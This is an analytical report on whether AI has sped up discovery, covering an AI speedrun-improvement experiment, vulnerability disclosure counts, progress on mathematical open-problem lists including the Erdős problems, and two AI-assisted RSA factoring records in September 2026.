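Six AI models then tried to improve on record 78, with up to $10,000 each for the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when the researchers retested it. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, and rejected some of the others as too brittle.

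These horizons depend heavily on the human baseline, and a tenfold increase in the assumed human cost raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, the horizon falls to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

Earlier test runs also showed how an agent can benefit from other people's later work. Starting from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that a contributor had made after that record. METR didn't use those runs as evidence.

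### Has discovery accelerated?

In August 2026, METR examined many public records of discovery to see whether progress had sped up around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers checked their work. Discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, and discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat. There was no clear change in the rate of discovery of methods for making algorithms more efficient.

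It is hard to tell from AI credits alone how much AI has contributed to the rise in disclosed vulnerabilities. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Their records credit AI with finding 15 of the 36. Microsoft disclosed 1,927 vulnerabilities by 11 August 2026, about 2.5 times the rate of 2025, but only 26 of them have any AI credit. Either most of the people who used AI to find these flaws, inside or outside Microsoft, didn't say so, or something other than AI caused most of the increase.

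Optimisation records are easier to interpret because many of them keep the problem and the hardware fixed. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, measured on one machine against the same older version. The pace of improvement hasn't increased for Stockfish, for solvers for scheduling-type problems, or for the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices.

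METR finds this puzzling because researchers have reported many successes using AI for optimisation. AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. People may also have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities than on improving public algorithms, which would partly explain the difference between the fields.

To measure progress in mathematics, METR used five lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve any of them:

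| List | Problems | Solved, by METR's count | Solved with AI by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 23, split into 28 parts | 12 parts, the last in 1998 | none |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5 | the Jacobian conjecture |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | none |
| The Open Problems Project | 78 | 17, of which 13 by 2010 | none |
| Ben Green's open problems (2018) | 100 | 13 from 2019 to 2025 | Problem 44 and half of Problem 100 |

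Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro resolved Green's Problem 44. OpenAI's Astra model answered half of Problem 100 by constructing a kind of group (an algebraic structure) that nobody had known to exist.

METR calls these three solutions weak evidence of acceleration. Most of the lists are too short, and their solutions too rare, to have a steady rate for comparison. Green's list comes closest to having one, at just under two solutions a year. At that rate, mathematicians would have solved one or two problems in the eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025. They solved three, counting the half-problem and one that METR doesn't attribute to AI. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, three or more would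 come in eight months about 13% of the time.

The lists also overlap. The Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, is on both Smale's list and the Millennium list, so combining the lists would count his proof twice.

### The Erdős problems

A longer list, such as the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, would provide more data. Erdős posed thousands of problems before his death in 1996, and Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. By August 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The mathematician Terence Tao started a public log of AI's contributions.

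Solutions have clearly become more frequent, but it is hard to say how frequent they used to be. Bloom warns that he may mark a problem as solved decades after someone solved it. METR instead dated each solution by the publication year of the paper cited for it. By this measure, the rate of solutions rose in 2024 as well as in 2026. METR has no good explanation for the 2024 increase, which makes it harder to be sure that AI caused all of the 2026 increase.

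A researcher who dates a solution by its announcement can be wrong by decades. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, who had been working with Price, announced that an AI model had solved Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a paper from 1977, 48 years earlier.

Many problems were listed as "open" only because nobody connected with the site knew of a solution. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using its Gemini model to go through 700 of the site's "open" problems. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from finding existing solutions, which is useful but is little evidence of how well AI can prove new theorems.

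AI also tended to solve the easiest neglected problems first. At the start of 2026, the solutions it found without human help were mostly short and used standard techniques. But in May 2026, an OpenAI model used methods from a distant branch of mathematics to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem from 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be the same distance apart.

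The log rarely includes failures. If a hobbyist tries a hundred problems and posts one solution, the other ninety-nine attempts go unrecorded. A second DeepMind team did report its failures. Its agent solved nine of the 353 problems it tried, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, including those that failed, each solution cost about $12,000.

The number of attempts also increased greatly. In the 20 months to August 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved, including some that others had solved years earlier. He then added a comment section, and a community formed around the site. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that, at least until the unit distance result, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new AI results. The list had also grown from a couple of hundred problems to nearly a thousand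 by the time comments opened, which gave people more to solve.

As with the solve rates at picoCTF, the increase could come from more people using AI or from better AI, and the log doesn't show how much each contributed.

AI's share can also rise because people stop working on the problems. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying now that AI can solve them, and Tao has stepped back from the community to do other work. If people and AI each solve five problems a month, and people then drop to one, AI's share rises from 50% to 83% even though AI still solves five.

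### Two factoring records in 16 days

Effort and ability are easier to separate for the RSA numbers, because mathematicians can estimate how much work it takes to factor each one. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and the challenge is to find those primes. The company RSA published the list in 1991 because the security of its encryption method depends on this problem being hard. It stopped offering prizes well over a decade ago, but people have kept trying to factor the numbers.

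The record for factoring RSA numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September.

AI's role in the first record became public only after several days. On 4 September, Hall wrote in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had seemingly not used AI, though there were conflicting reports. Lu published a technical account five days later. According to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the account describes how Cognition's Devin agents helped to write and optimise the code, tune its settings and organise the computation.

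Neither record needed a new algorithm. Lu used the general number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size, and an existing open-source program for it. The agents helped to move the slowest parts of the program to graphics processors (GPUs). Weis also used AI to adapt existing software for GPUs, as Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains. For a number *N*, the sieve's work grows roughly in proportion to

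```
exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))
```

| Number | Bits | Date | Estimated work (RSA-250 = 1) | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 1 | not comparable |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | 2.6 | 13.4 years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | 6.7 | about 30 years |

The first jump combined new effort with better engineering. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation and was "certainly feasible". So a specialist team with enough computers could probably have broken the record earlier. Lu's computation would have cost about $414,000 at market prices, a large sum to spend on a contest without a prize, but it ran on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

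The better engineering also cut the cost of sieving, which took most of the computing time. Lu estimates that sieving cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best methods previously made public. This saving more than made up for the larger number. But part of it came from moving to GPUs, which human programmers could also have done, so it doesn't measure what the agents added.

The second jump seems to have come mostly from more computing. RSA-896 should need about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and it used about 2.2 times as much GPU time. If the GPUs were similar, the software had become only slightly more efficient. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis also used idle GPUs.

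AI probably helped mainly by reducing the expert programming work enough for one engineer to attempt a record that had needed a specialist team. That is a real increase in what AI can do, but setting two records in 16 days after six years without one makes it look more sudden than it was. To compare the old and new programs on the same number and the same GPUs, researchers would first have to adapt the old one. They could instead ask several engineers to do that adaptation, with and without AI agents, and compare the hours they take and the speed of the resulting programs.
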